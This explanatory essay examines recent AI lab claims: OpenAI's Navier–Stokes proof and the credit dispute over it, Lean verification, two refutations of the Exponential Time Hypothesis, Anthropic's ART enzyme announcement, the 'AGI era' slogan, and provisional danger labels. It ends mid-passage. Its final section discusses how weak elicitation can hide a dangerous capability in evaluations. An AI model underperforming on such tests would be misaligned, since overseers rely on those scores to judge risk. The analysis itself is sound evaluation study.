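The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, treating it as continuous instead of as a collection of molecules. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* = −∇*p* + ν∆*u* + *f*, with ∇ · *u* = 0.

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity at each point, *p* is the pressure divided by the density, ν is the viscosity, or internal friction, and *f* is any outside force, such as gravity or the push of a propeller. The second equation means the fluid cannot be compressed. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed somewhere within a finite time. They call this a singularity, or "blowup".

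The official problem consists of four statements, and proving any one of them solves it. In statements A and B, the fluid's motion always stays smooth, while in C and D it can break down. OpenAI's system proved C, for unbounded space, and D, for space that repeats periodically. A fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can develop a singularity while its energy stays finite. The singularity forms in a vortex that spirals inwards, growing longer and thinner as it speeds up.

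The problem is hard because the force must be smooth. If any force were allowed, a mathematician could pick a velocity that blows up, put it into the equation and solve for the force *f* that would produce it. That force would normally blow up as well, so the result would be worthless. In OpenAI's solution, the acceleration, pressure and viscosity terms become enormous but cancel so precisely that the remaining force stays smooth.

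Two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had pioneered this approach. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that they built solutions from an infinite sequence of layers, each free of singularities, that together produce a singularity. By 2023 they had used the method on a version of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. But adding up the layers made the force rough. The remaining step was to keep it smooth, as the Clay problem requires.

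OpenAI's proof solves the problem as written, although many experts picture the problem without an outside force, according to Scientific American. The proof doesn't show whether a fluid can blow up without that force. It also has no immediate practical consequences, since real fluids are made of molecules and cannot move infinitely fast.

### From a rumour to an announcement

Mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent about a year extending Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method with the help of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Buckmaster described the collaboration as personal, with no official involvement by either employer.

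| Date in 2026 | Buckmaster and Alpöge | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 August | Prove blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force | |
| 22 August | Finish checking that proof in Lean | |
| 28 August | | Starts training a new internal model |
| 1 September | | Hears that two Millennium Prize problems have been solved, and sets the model to work on the open ones |
| 5 September | | Has a Navier–Stokes proof, about 88 hours after launching the first agents |
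| 6 September | Learn of OpenAI's proof | Finishes the Lean check, which took 17 hours, and offers a joint release |
| 7 September | Post three results just before midnight, with Buckmaster's statement | |
| 8 September | | Announces its proof |

The rumour was wrong. Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved the Euler problem with an outside force, which is not a Millennium Prize problem, and they had not done it for Anthropic. The anonymous rumour had prompted OpenAI to spend millions of dollars on computing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had heard that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem and was "curious if ours could do it too", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

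Willison (2026), in a post also called *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, compares this with computer security, where a rumour of a flaw can now be enough for someone to send AI agents to find it. Mathematicians may face the same problem, because knowing that an answer is within reach is useful even to a competitor who knows nothing about the method.

OpenAI and Buckmaster gave different accounts of the offer on 6 September. OpenAI said it contacted the pair because it believed they had also solved Navier–Stokes, and that it proposed releasing the results together and recognising their priority. According to Buckmaster, OpenAI proposed either to publish a day after the pair posted their Euler result or to have him write the paper on OpenAI's result. He alleged that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI wanted Alpöge removed from authorship because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. Buckmaster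 declined both proposals. He said that when he threatened to make the discussions public, Bubeck asked, "Why would you ruin your career?" OpenAI did not address that exchange in its announcement.

The announcement also does not mention that Buckmaster had written to OpenAI on 3 September, two days before the agents found their proof, to say that he and Alpöge would soon post work in the area. An OpenAI mathematician replied the same day, asking for details so that the two groups could avoid competing. Buckmaster put off a conversation until the following week. OpenAI therefore had a chance to slow down before it had a proof, though it could not yet have known exactly what the pair had proved.

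### What Lean verified

In May, OpenAI gave nine mathematicians about two weeks with its unit distance proof before announcing it. In September, it announced the Navier–Stokes proof two days after its own Lean check. Lean made this safe because OpenAI published the files, so nobody had to trust the company or wait for referees to know that the argument was valid.

Someone must still confirm that the formal statement, including every definition it depends on, expresses the intended problem. For Navier–Stokes, that means checking how the file defines a smooth force, finite energy and a solution. If the author had accidentally left out the requirement that the force be smooth, Lean could have accepted the trivial construction described above, in which one picks a velocity and calculates the force from it, because every step would have been valid.

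Readers made the same point in comments on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026). One warned that people who don't know Lean cannot tell what they have formalised when an AI system writes the code. Another thought a badly encoded statement was more likely than a bug in Lean itself. People can compare the Lean statement with the official wording of the Clay problem.

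Until recently, translating a proof of this size into Lean would have taken far too long to be useful in a race. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) uses a rule of thumb of 40 hours per page for an undergraduate textbook and assumes that a research paper takes 20 times as long. At that rate, OpenAI's 166-page paper would take one person 132,800 hours, or more than 60 years of full-time work. GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's leading public model, translated it in 17 hours. The factor of 20 is a guess, and many copies of the model may have worked at once, but even if the estimate is ten times too high, the translation would have taken one person years.

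This speed has given Lean a new use as a time-stamp. Fortnow observed that both sides were using it to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form that people can follow. Buckmaster and Alpöge held back a fourth result, on a somewhat easier version of Navier–Stokes, because its Lean check was not finished. But a Lean file can only serve as a time-stamp once it is public, and outsiders cannot confirm that the pair's Euler proof passed on 22 August or that OpenAI's proof passed on 6 September. These dates matter little for priority here, because OpenAI concedes the forced Euler result to Buckmaster and Alpöge and claims only Navier–Stokes and a separate Euler result without an outside force.

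### How much people steered the system

OpenAI described its model as "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra" and still in training. Nobody outside the company could use it, so no outsider could repeat the experiment, though the announcement explains the procedure in some detail.

OpenAI ran many copies of the model at once as agents. They could execute code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages within groups. Researchers gave different groups different versions of each problem. Some received statements A and B of the Navier–Stokes problem, and others C and D. They also set easier problems, and nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to show that solutions to the Euler equations can blow up without any outside force.

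That success persuaded the researchers to concentrate on Navier–Stokes. They moved agents from the other Millennium problems, gave them the Euler solution and switched to a further-trained version of the model when one became available. They also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to others. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and received this kind of guidance. Dan Roberts of OpenAI compared the researchers to a bumblebee "cross-pollinating across different groups", according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*.

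On this account, the agents supplied the mathematics, and people decided where to look and which ideas to spread. Those decisions could matter a great deal, but without the prompts and messages it is impossible to tell how much mathematical judgement went into them. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) described the proof as the work of mathematicians and AI models together, which is closer to OpenAI's description than to the headlines about AI solving the problem alone.

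Buckmaster said he was first told that the model had been given only the problem statement, and that he learned of the larger effort only as Bubeck's colleagues sent in corrections during the call. If so, the public account was more accurate than what he was first told privately. OpenAI said it had offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all its prompts. That would have been a useful outside check, although they were not ideal auditors because they had a competing claim.

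The scale of the work would also have kept most outsiders from repeating it. The agents used about 300 billion output tokens across all the problems, including 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, and Live Science reported that OpenAI gave the same figure for what a similar effort would cost a customer. At that price, the Navier–Stokes tokens alone would cost $6.5 million.

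### Whether unpublished work helped

Buckmaster and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether the model had been trained on those sessions or had access to them. OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data. He asked again about training and, he wrote, "I did not get an answer". He was also suspicious of OpenAI's approach, because he knew of almost nobody else attacking the Clay problem using a smooth external force. But he said he did not know whether OpenAI had used the pair's data and was not accusing anyone.

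OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen any of the pair's work before its release, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. Bubeck told reporters, "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. In the announcement, however, OpenAI said it could not rule out that "de-identified data derived from their usage of our products" had helped improve its models, though it considered this unlikely.

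The reservation covers the question that Buckmaster said had gone unanswered. De-identifying a conversation removes the details that show whose it was, but not necessarily the mathematical ideas in it. The dates don't rule out the possibility either, since the pair had their Euler proof almost two weeks before OpenAI started training the new model. Axios reported that OpenAI does not train on enterprise customers' conversations by default, while users of personal accounts have to opt out. Live Science reported that it was unclear whether an enterprise agreement covered Buckmaster's use of Codex.

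Similarity between the proofs is weak evidence of copying. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's but that, according to Bubeck, its Euler proof used totally different means. Altman wrote that the approaches appeared to be different, which Buckmaster disputed. A shared public source could explain a resemblance. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their method, OpenAI's paper cites it, and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet. Statements C and D also explicitly allow an outside force, so a team that tried all four statements would have had some agents exploring that approach without a tip.

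OpenAI says it started the effort after hearing the rumour, so the rumour certainly helped. It is not known whether the pair's drafts helped too. An outside auditor with access to the training data might be able to find out, but no such audit appears to have been published by early December 2026, and news coverage of the question seems to have stopped in September. OpenAI's reservation is therefore still the most informative public statement on the matter. It is more candid than a flat denial, but the company did not explain how it arrived at the word "unlikely".

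### What the hurry cost

Buckmaster and Alpöge had planned to spend longer making their proofs readable, but they released them early because word of their progress had reached OpenAI. Buckmaster wrote that the Euler paper "can only be described as AI slop. I am sorry for this." The Lean check of the Euler proof had been complete for more than two weeks, so the rush left the paper poorly explained but did not make the result less certain.

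OpenAI's paper had the same defect. On 23 September, Landymore (2026), in *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense of How OpenAI's Agents Solved One of the…*, quoted two mathematicians who had spoken to the American broadcaster NPR. James Maynard of Oxford said it was very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said the paper "doesn't teach us much" as it stood but could help the field after serious rewriting.

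Some of this would have happened without a race. Buckmaster called the first AI-generated proof that Alpöge sent him the most horrendous he had ever read, and the pair were still not satisfied after two weeks of working around the clock. People write obscure proofs too. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalled spending many hours as a student on a handwritten manuscript of a now famous lemma. He checked every step but had no answer when his adviser asked for the intuition. Every reader of a Lean file is in a similar position, except that a computer has checked the steps.

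Still, OpenAI published three days after its agents found the proof and gave no scientific reason for the rush. It said it wanted to inform the world about the pace of AI progress, and it did not intend to claim the prize. Waiting a few weeks would have given its mathematicians time to improve the paper and Buckmaster and Alpöge time to finish theirs.

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter on 11 September. *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* (Voss, 2026) reports that they criticised AI companies for putting competitive speed ahead of verification, attribution and the passing on of mathematical understanding. The complaints about attribution and understanding fit this case, but the one about verification doesn't, because both sides had checked their published theorems in Lean. The European Mathematical Society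 was warmer, calling the result a milestone and joining in "admiration and celebration", but it too said that questions of authorship and credit needed to be resolved. It also considered the use of a model that other scientists could not access a major problem for open science.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis, refuted twice

Seven weeks later, OpenAI and Anthropic announced the same theorem on the same day. In between, OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts on open problems at once, some checked in Lean. This time it did disclose the model's success rate, which was under 10% of the problems it was given, as Fortnow noted in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026).

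The new theorem concerned 3-SAT, a basic problem in computer science. The task is to decide whether *n* true-or-false variables can be assigned values that meet every condition on a list, where each condition involves at most three variables. Trying all the assignments takes about 2^(*n*) steps. Some algorithms are faster, but in 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that every algorithm needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* above zero. Researchers had used it to argue that many other problems are hard.

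OpenAI's algorithm takes roughly 2^(*O*(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)) steps. The fraction log log *n* / √log *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so for any fixed *c* > 0, the exponent eventually falls below *cn*. The hypothesis is therefore false. Results that depended on it lose their support, but they may still be true.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When it had the result | By 25 October, the date on the manuscript | 16 October, for the core algorithm |
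| When it announced | 26 October | 26 October in the United States, after OpenAI |
| What it released | A paper, and a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound | A paper and a Lean proof |

Anthropic had held its result for ten days when OpenAI announced its own. OpenAI had held its result for at least a day, and the manuscript's date doesn't show when the model found the proof. Anthropic's paper mentions OpenAI's claim, so Anthropic knew of that claim before it finished the version it released. It is unclear whether Anthropic had planned to publish that week anyway.

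According to the provenance statement for Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) on Hexagon, an online repository for papers, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm "with 14M output tokens and no human input", and Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. Two labels on the entry mark the text as mainly AI-generated and "some parts" of it as understood by people. These labels are unusually useful because they identify the work that remains instead of casting vague doubt on the result.

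Outsiders cannot verify the date, the number of tokens or the absence of human input. The reported 14 million tokens is about one nine-thousandth of OpenAI's figure for Navier–Stokes, but it may cover only the successful run, and the statement doesn't mention failed ones. Anthropic could have made its date checkable by posting an encrypted copy of the proof on 16 October, as the First Proof organisers did with their answers in February. That would have protected its priority without Anthropic having to rush the paper.

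Outside confirmation came much faster than it had for Navier–Stokes. On 27 October Stefan Szeider of TU Wien, a university in Vienna, published *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, a note on OpenAI's paper. He reported that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, but for a weaker bound than the one in the paper. A person had to check this, because Lean cannot check whether a statement matches what its writers meant. The weaker bound also contradicts the hypothesis, so the difference doesn't affect the refutation.

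Szeider also calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a fact the paper had left out. No computer could store an input large enough to benefit. The theorem matters for theory, but it provides no faster way to solve practical problems.

By 28 October the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof that gave up some of the algorithm's speed for clarity. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow recommended that readers start with O'Donnell's version. He had not verified the proof himself but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false. OpenAI had also arranged for Impagliazzo, Paturi and a third theorist, Ryan Williams, to verify and study its proof. Unlike in May, the company commissioned this review after the announcement.

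Having two proofs made the result more secure from the start, because a badly encoded statement in one Lean file would not have mattered unless the other file also had a fault. Competition had produced a kind of replication, and it did so again in November, when both companies proved that the complexity classes VP and VNP differ, as Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) reported. This time, neither company had to persuade outside mathematicians to give up their own publication plans. Doing so had caused most of the bitterness in September.

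## Disputes over the words "discovery" and "AGI"

The evidence for a result can be sound even if the result isn't new or doesn't matter much. OpenAI's Erdős post of October 2025, for example, wrongly described real solutions as new. Two more announcements started arguments in September 2026, though hardly anyone doubted the measurements. Biologists objected when Anthropic described a pattern in the DNA of viruses as a discovery. Sceptics questioned OpenAI's suggestion that its GPT-6 Astra model had begun the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most mental tasks.

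### What Claude found

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, published on 23 September 2026, introduced the company's molecular biology group, formed that spring, and announced the group's first result. Anthropic wrote that Claude had "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system in bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria.

Anthropic acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA. The new part was a partner gene and a row of evenly spaced DNA repeats beside the enzyme's gene. Anthropic named the whole arrangement "array-associated reverse transcriptases", or ART.

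The search began with a single instruction to look for new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins. Constantin (2026) writes in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that one agent carried out each task while another reviewed the work, and that agents could open new tasks as they went. The agents collected about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases and scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes. After 21.5 hours and 949 sessions, which headlines reported as "950 agents", they had filed 19 reports for people to read.

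ART came from a side investigation. An agent looking at raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". According to Constantin, it then counted the repeats, checked whether they matched any known system and looked for earlier papers on them before reporting the find.

Anthropic's scientists think this is where language models can help most. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues point out that an ordinary computer search sorts sequences by features its designers chose in advance, so it misses oddities that nobody thought to list. A human expert can spot them but can't read a database of this size. The argument is reasonable, but one find doesn't show how often the method works, which also depends on what became of the other 18 reports.

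"Autonomously" is accurate for the search but not for everything after it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) compares the company's own descriptions. According to the announcement, the scientists contributed only "the initial prompt and the lab work". But the technical report says that after the search, "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the system was found "mostly, though not entirely, by Claude", which is closer to the technical report than the announcement is.

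### What "reminiscent of CRISPR" implied

CRISPR is an immune system in bacteria. The bacterium stores pieces of viral DNA between the repeats in a CRISPR array. It copies these into short RNAs, each of which guides a protein to cut matching DNA. Biologists turned this mechanism into a tool for editing genes.

ART resembles CRISPR in its layout. Its arrays contain 3 to 21 copies of a unit about 200 DNA letters long, and Anthropic's laboratory tests showed that the array produces distinct short RNAs. In published data from one phage, these made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection, so the virus probably has a use for them. But ART has none of the *cas* genes that CRISPR systems carry nearby, and Yoon and colleagues "have not shown that the RT is active" or that it works on these RNAs.

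Anthropic's best argument for the comparison is that only a handful of known systems share ART's set of features, and all of them can cut, copy or paste DNA. That makes ART worth studying, but so few cases are a weak basis for predicting what it does. The announcement also opened with restriction enzymes, a heat-resistant enzyme from a Yellowstone hot spring and CRISPR, all natural curiosities that went on to transform biology. Because these examples are all successes, readers would also need to know how many odd patterns in DNA turned out to be unimportant.

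According to *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (张, 2026), Anthropic still has to find out what the short RNAs target, what the partner protein does and how the phage regulates the system. The usual way to start would be to purify the enzyme and test whether it makes DNA from ART's RNAs, then repeat the test with the enzyme's active site disabled. Biologists could also delete the array or the partner gene from a phage and compare how well it infects bacteria. Evidence that the RNAs guide the enzyme to particular sequences would make the comparison with CRISPR much stronger.

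These experiments could easily take months, and there is no equivalent of Lean to speed up the checking. CRISPR took far longer. Researchers first reported its repeats in 1987 and only showed experimentally in 2007 that the repeats protect bacteria from viruses.

### Whether the pattern was new

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told The New York Times that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The story, which The Irish Times republished as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), reported that the team had been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre first came across the enzymes in 2022, in unusually large phages, and his group nicknamed them "jumbotrons" but had published nothing about them.

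The four years refer to the enzymes, but Anthropic claimed the repeats were new. Mestre was less exact about the repeats, saying "we were aware of these repeats more than one year ago", which would still be well before Anthropic's search. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes in San Francisco, also said "many of us know about these systems".

Anthropic replied that it was "not aware of any previously published work describing the ART system". This doesn't contradict Mestre, whose work was unpublished. Scientists usually give priority to whoever publishes first, so Anthropic has a fair claim to the first public description of ART. But "discovered" on its own suggests that nobody knew about ART before, which Mestre's and Shipman's accounts make doubtful. The agent's literature search could not have settled this, because the agent could find only what others had made public.

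Mestre was also concerned that Claude might have learned from his team. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* reports that the group had used Anthropic's models regularly for three years. Mestre wanted to know whether Claude had reached the result by its own reasoning or partly with the help of his work. He raised this as a possibility without making an accusation, much as Tristan Buckmaster had done with OpenAI earlier that month.

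Anthropic's denial was firmer than OpenAI's. It said Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts" and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. Outsiders can't check either statement without seeing the training data. Yoon and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. In the session records, the agent recognises the repeats in the DNA in front of it, and the researchers traced this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA in general, so Claude didn't need to remember anyone's notes to notice the pattern. The records can't rule out that something in its training made it more likely to look there, but there is no evidence that it did. Mestre said he would stop using Claude anyway.

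### Whether it was a discovery

The most widely shared criticism came from the biologist Lucas Harrington, who wrote on X that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. The head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post.

James O'Donnell took a similar view in MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*. He explained that one possible route to a breakthrough is to find an odd sequence, learn what its enzyme does and then make the enzyme do something useful. ART is at the start of that route. According to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of the article, O'Donnell accepted that cutting 200,000 candidates down to a few is real scientific work, and notable for a general-purpose chatbot. He thought the problem was presenting Claude as the discoverer rather than a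 tool, which leaves readers with a choice of "breakthrough or bust".

Feng Zhang of MIT, a CRISPR pioneer who had reviewed the preprint, was more positive. Anthropic quoted him as calling the finding "genuinely intriguing" and saying that it "merits further investigation". That recommendation is compatible with Harrington's view that the important work had yet to be done.

Harrington's standard is stricter than ordinary usage. Biologists commonly say that someone discovered a gene or a species before anyone knows much about it, and Anthropic's own account says CRISPR "was first noticed as an unusual repeat sequence". Duede and Friedman argue in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery* that credit should depend on successfully dealing with gaps in knowledge, and that a discoverer doesn't need capacities such as self-awareness or broad understanding. By that standard Claude can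 be credited with noticing the array, but the larger gap remains because nobody yet knows what the array is for.

The main problem with Anthropic's headline was that "novel enzyme system" suggests a working mechanism, when the company had only an arrangement of genes and some RNA. Anthropic acknowledged in the announcement that the system's function was unknown, and Amodei wrote that its usefulness, "if any", was not yet clear.

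More accurate wording was available from the start. *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System* (2026), a Reuters report in the Deccan Chronicle, used "helped", which implies that people also contributed. Yoon and colleagues wrote in their abstract that language models can "initiate biological discoveries", a more modest claim than their title makes. After Anthropic edited its page on 28 October, the headline still said "discovers", but the link-preview summary read "Claude agents found an enzyme system whose function is still unknown". An even better headline would have been "Claude finds undescribed DNA repeats beside a known viral enzyme", followed by a sentence saying that nobody had shown the enzyme to be active.

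### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he thought people might come to see the model as the arrival of AGI. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there", and that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era".

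Brockman stated the slogan without qualification, but he presented almost everything else as his own opinion and left users to decide whether Astra was AGI. Most users could not yet judge, because OpenAI first gave the model to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying customers "in the coming days". The slogan also spread further than the qualifications. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Claims We’re in the ‘AGI Era’ With Release of GPT-6 Astra* attributed the claim to the company and mocked the pitch as announcing "the beginning of what could be the start of the first stages" of an early AGI.

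OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Brockman did not cite that definition or any other in the remarks Axios reported. If he had, reporters could have asked which kinds of work OpenAI had measured and which people it had compared the model with.

OpenAI's evidence was impressive but didn't show that Astra outperforms people at most paid work. Its launch post opened with near-perfect scores on research mathematics, the games of ARC-AGI-3 and a test of exploiting software flaws. In demonstrations, the model formatted a legal contract, built a 3D game and drafted a tax return. It had also helped improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers. These results are good reason to think that Astra can do many kinds of skilled work, but Axios cautioned that it remained to be seen how well the model would handle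 such tasks in the real world without critical errors.

### Tests that would give different answers

In its December 2024 report on the o3 preview, ARC Prize warned that passing its benchmark did not amount to achieving AGI. It suggested that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses the term "Minimal AGI" for a system that can do the mental tasks people can typically do. In a 2025 interview for the company's podcast, he proposed a two-stage test: a broad set of tasks, then a deliberate search for failures. Co-founder Demis Hassabis requires the full range of human cognitive abilities for AGI, and has suggested an experiment based on Einstein's work, The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026.

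| Standard | What would count as AGI | What applying it to GPT-6 Astra would involve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Comparing it with workers across a large share of occupations |
| ARC Prize | Nobody can find tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI | Continuing to design new tasks after it has mastered the old ones |
| Legg | Matching typical people on a wide range of tasks, then surviving months of attempts to find one it fails | Giving a team of testers time and full access |
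| Hassabis | Deriving general relativity after training only on what people knew in 1911 | Training a new model, since Astra has already read about relativity |

Legg's standard for AGI is what typical people can do. Hassabis's experiment requires something that almost no person in history could have done, so a system might easily pass Legg's test and fail Hassabis's. Failing Hassabis's test would also be hard to interpret, because too little writing may survive from before 1911 to train a capable model.

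Neither man seems to think AGI has arrived. The Free Press Journal reported that Hassabis expected it within two to three years. On 25 November, almost three months after Astra's release, Legg provisionally put the chance of Minimal AGI before 2028 at 65%, according to the news site Digg. Both work for a competitor of OpenAI, which gives them a reason not to concede that AGI has arrived, but they also define the term more strictly than Brockman did in his briefing.

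### Why more testing would not settle every claim

When OpenAI announced o3's FrontierMath score in December 2024, the claim was unverified because nobody outside the company had run the test on that model. Releasing the tested model would have let others run it. ART's importance, by contrast, is unverified because the experiments needed to check it take months, even in a well-equipped laboratory. Until they are done, Anthropic can only wait or make a weaker claim.

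More time and access would not be enough to verify that an AGI era has arrived. Even if Astra scored 100% on every benchmark in OpenAI's launch post, Brockman and Hassabis could still disagree about whether it was AGI without either being wrong about the model. A developer that wants to use the term has to choose a definition and a test first, preferably before it knows the result. Otherwise it can pick whichever definition its new model meets.

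With only a few more words, Brockman could have told reporters that he personally considered Astra to be AGI, explained what he meant by the term and acknowledged that others set a higher bar. In its own announcement, the company could accurately have made only the narrower claim that Astra had nearly perfect scores on several difficult benchmarks, with the test setup stated for each.

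## Provisional labels for dangerous capabilities: Claude Opus 4 and Claude Mythos Preview

OpenAI and Anthropic define dangerous capabilities in advance, whereas Greg Brockman declared an AGI era without first choosing a definition. The two companies' safety policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that would make a model seriously useful for things such as making a biological weapon or attacking computer networks. Each company has promised stronger safeguards for any model that reaches a threshold.

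Anthropic's policy groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Until May 2025 all its models were under ASL-2, which includes training a model to refuse dangerous requests about weapons. ASL-3 adds stronger defences against misuse and model theft, designed to stop sophisticated attackers other than governments. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company must apply the higher level if a model reaches a capability threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is "sufficiently far below" it.

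OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A Critical model needs safeguards even during development. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision. Anthropic also judges its own compliance. Some laws now require developers to report such risks truthfully, but each company is still the first to decide whether its model has reached a threshold.

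### Safeguards before a verdict

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied the ASL-3 protections as a "precautionary and provisional action", without having determined whether the model needed them. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that in internal tests Opus 4 had advised novices on biological weapons more effectively than earlier models. Anthropic had ruled out a need for ASL-4. It said it would keep testing and might remove the ASL-3 protections if the model proved to be below the threshold.

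This label is more useful than "preview" or "experimental" because it identifies the open question, the precaution and the finding that would reverse it, but it gave no date by which Anthropic would have an answer.

The provisional label also made an older promise harder to apply. In 2023 Anthropic had committed to defining ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. When a journalist asked about this in May 2025, the company replied that it had since revised the policy and that the current version set thresholds for ASL-4. That version left out the detailed warning tests promised in 2023. Since Anthropic had only *treated* Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model, it could also argue that it had not reached ASL-3. Nothing suggests it chose the label for that reason.

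OpenAI did something similar two months later, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI acknowledged in the *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on biological and nuclear dangers, praised the decision in *Risky Business* as the kind of precaution that new technologies need.

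| Model | What the developer had concluded | What it did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | It had not determined whether the model needed ASL-3 | Released it with ASL-3 protections |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | It lacked definitive evidence of High capability in biology | Released it with the safeguards for High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | It could not rule out High capability in cybersecurity | Released it with the safeguards for High |
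| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The model's skill at attacking software made general release too risky | Gave it to selected organisations |
| Astra, August 2026 | It could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity | Slowed development and tightened security |

Developers did not always repeat the careful wording outside their technical documents. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, the report on testing and safety published with the model, describes the cybersecurity rating as precautionary, but Fortune (2026) quoted Sam Altman calling the model "our first model that hits 'high'". Altman stated as fact a danger that the system card treated as uncertain, and his statement would also have sounded to some customers like praise for a coding tool.

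OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra before releasing it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the company was expanding its safety tests and pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described the evidence that Astra might meet the company's Critical standard as "preliminary". OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The company released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first announcement.

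### Why a low score is weak evidence of safety

In most of the earlier disputes, critics suspected a developer of exaggerating what its model could do. With dangerous capabilities, a developer that wants to release its model quickly has reason to prefer a low score, so the most important unverified claim is that the model is *not* dangerous. That is much harder to establish, because a single success proves that a model has an ability, but a model may fail only because the tester handled it badly.

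A tester can miss a dangerous capability by chance. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing a harmful task on each independent try. A developer who tests it ten times has about a 35% chance of seeing only failures, and may conclude that the model can't do the task. Someone who tries 50 times has a 99.5% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9⁵⁰).

Weak elicitation adds to this error, and more attempts with the same poor setup won't remove it. A 2025 analysis of safety reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic collected several examples, all from models that are now long out of date:

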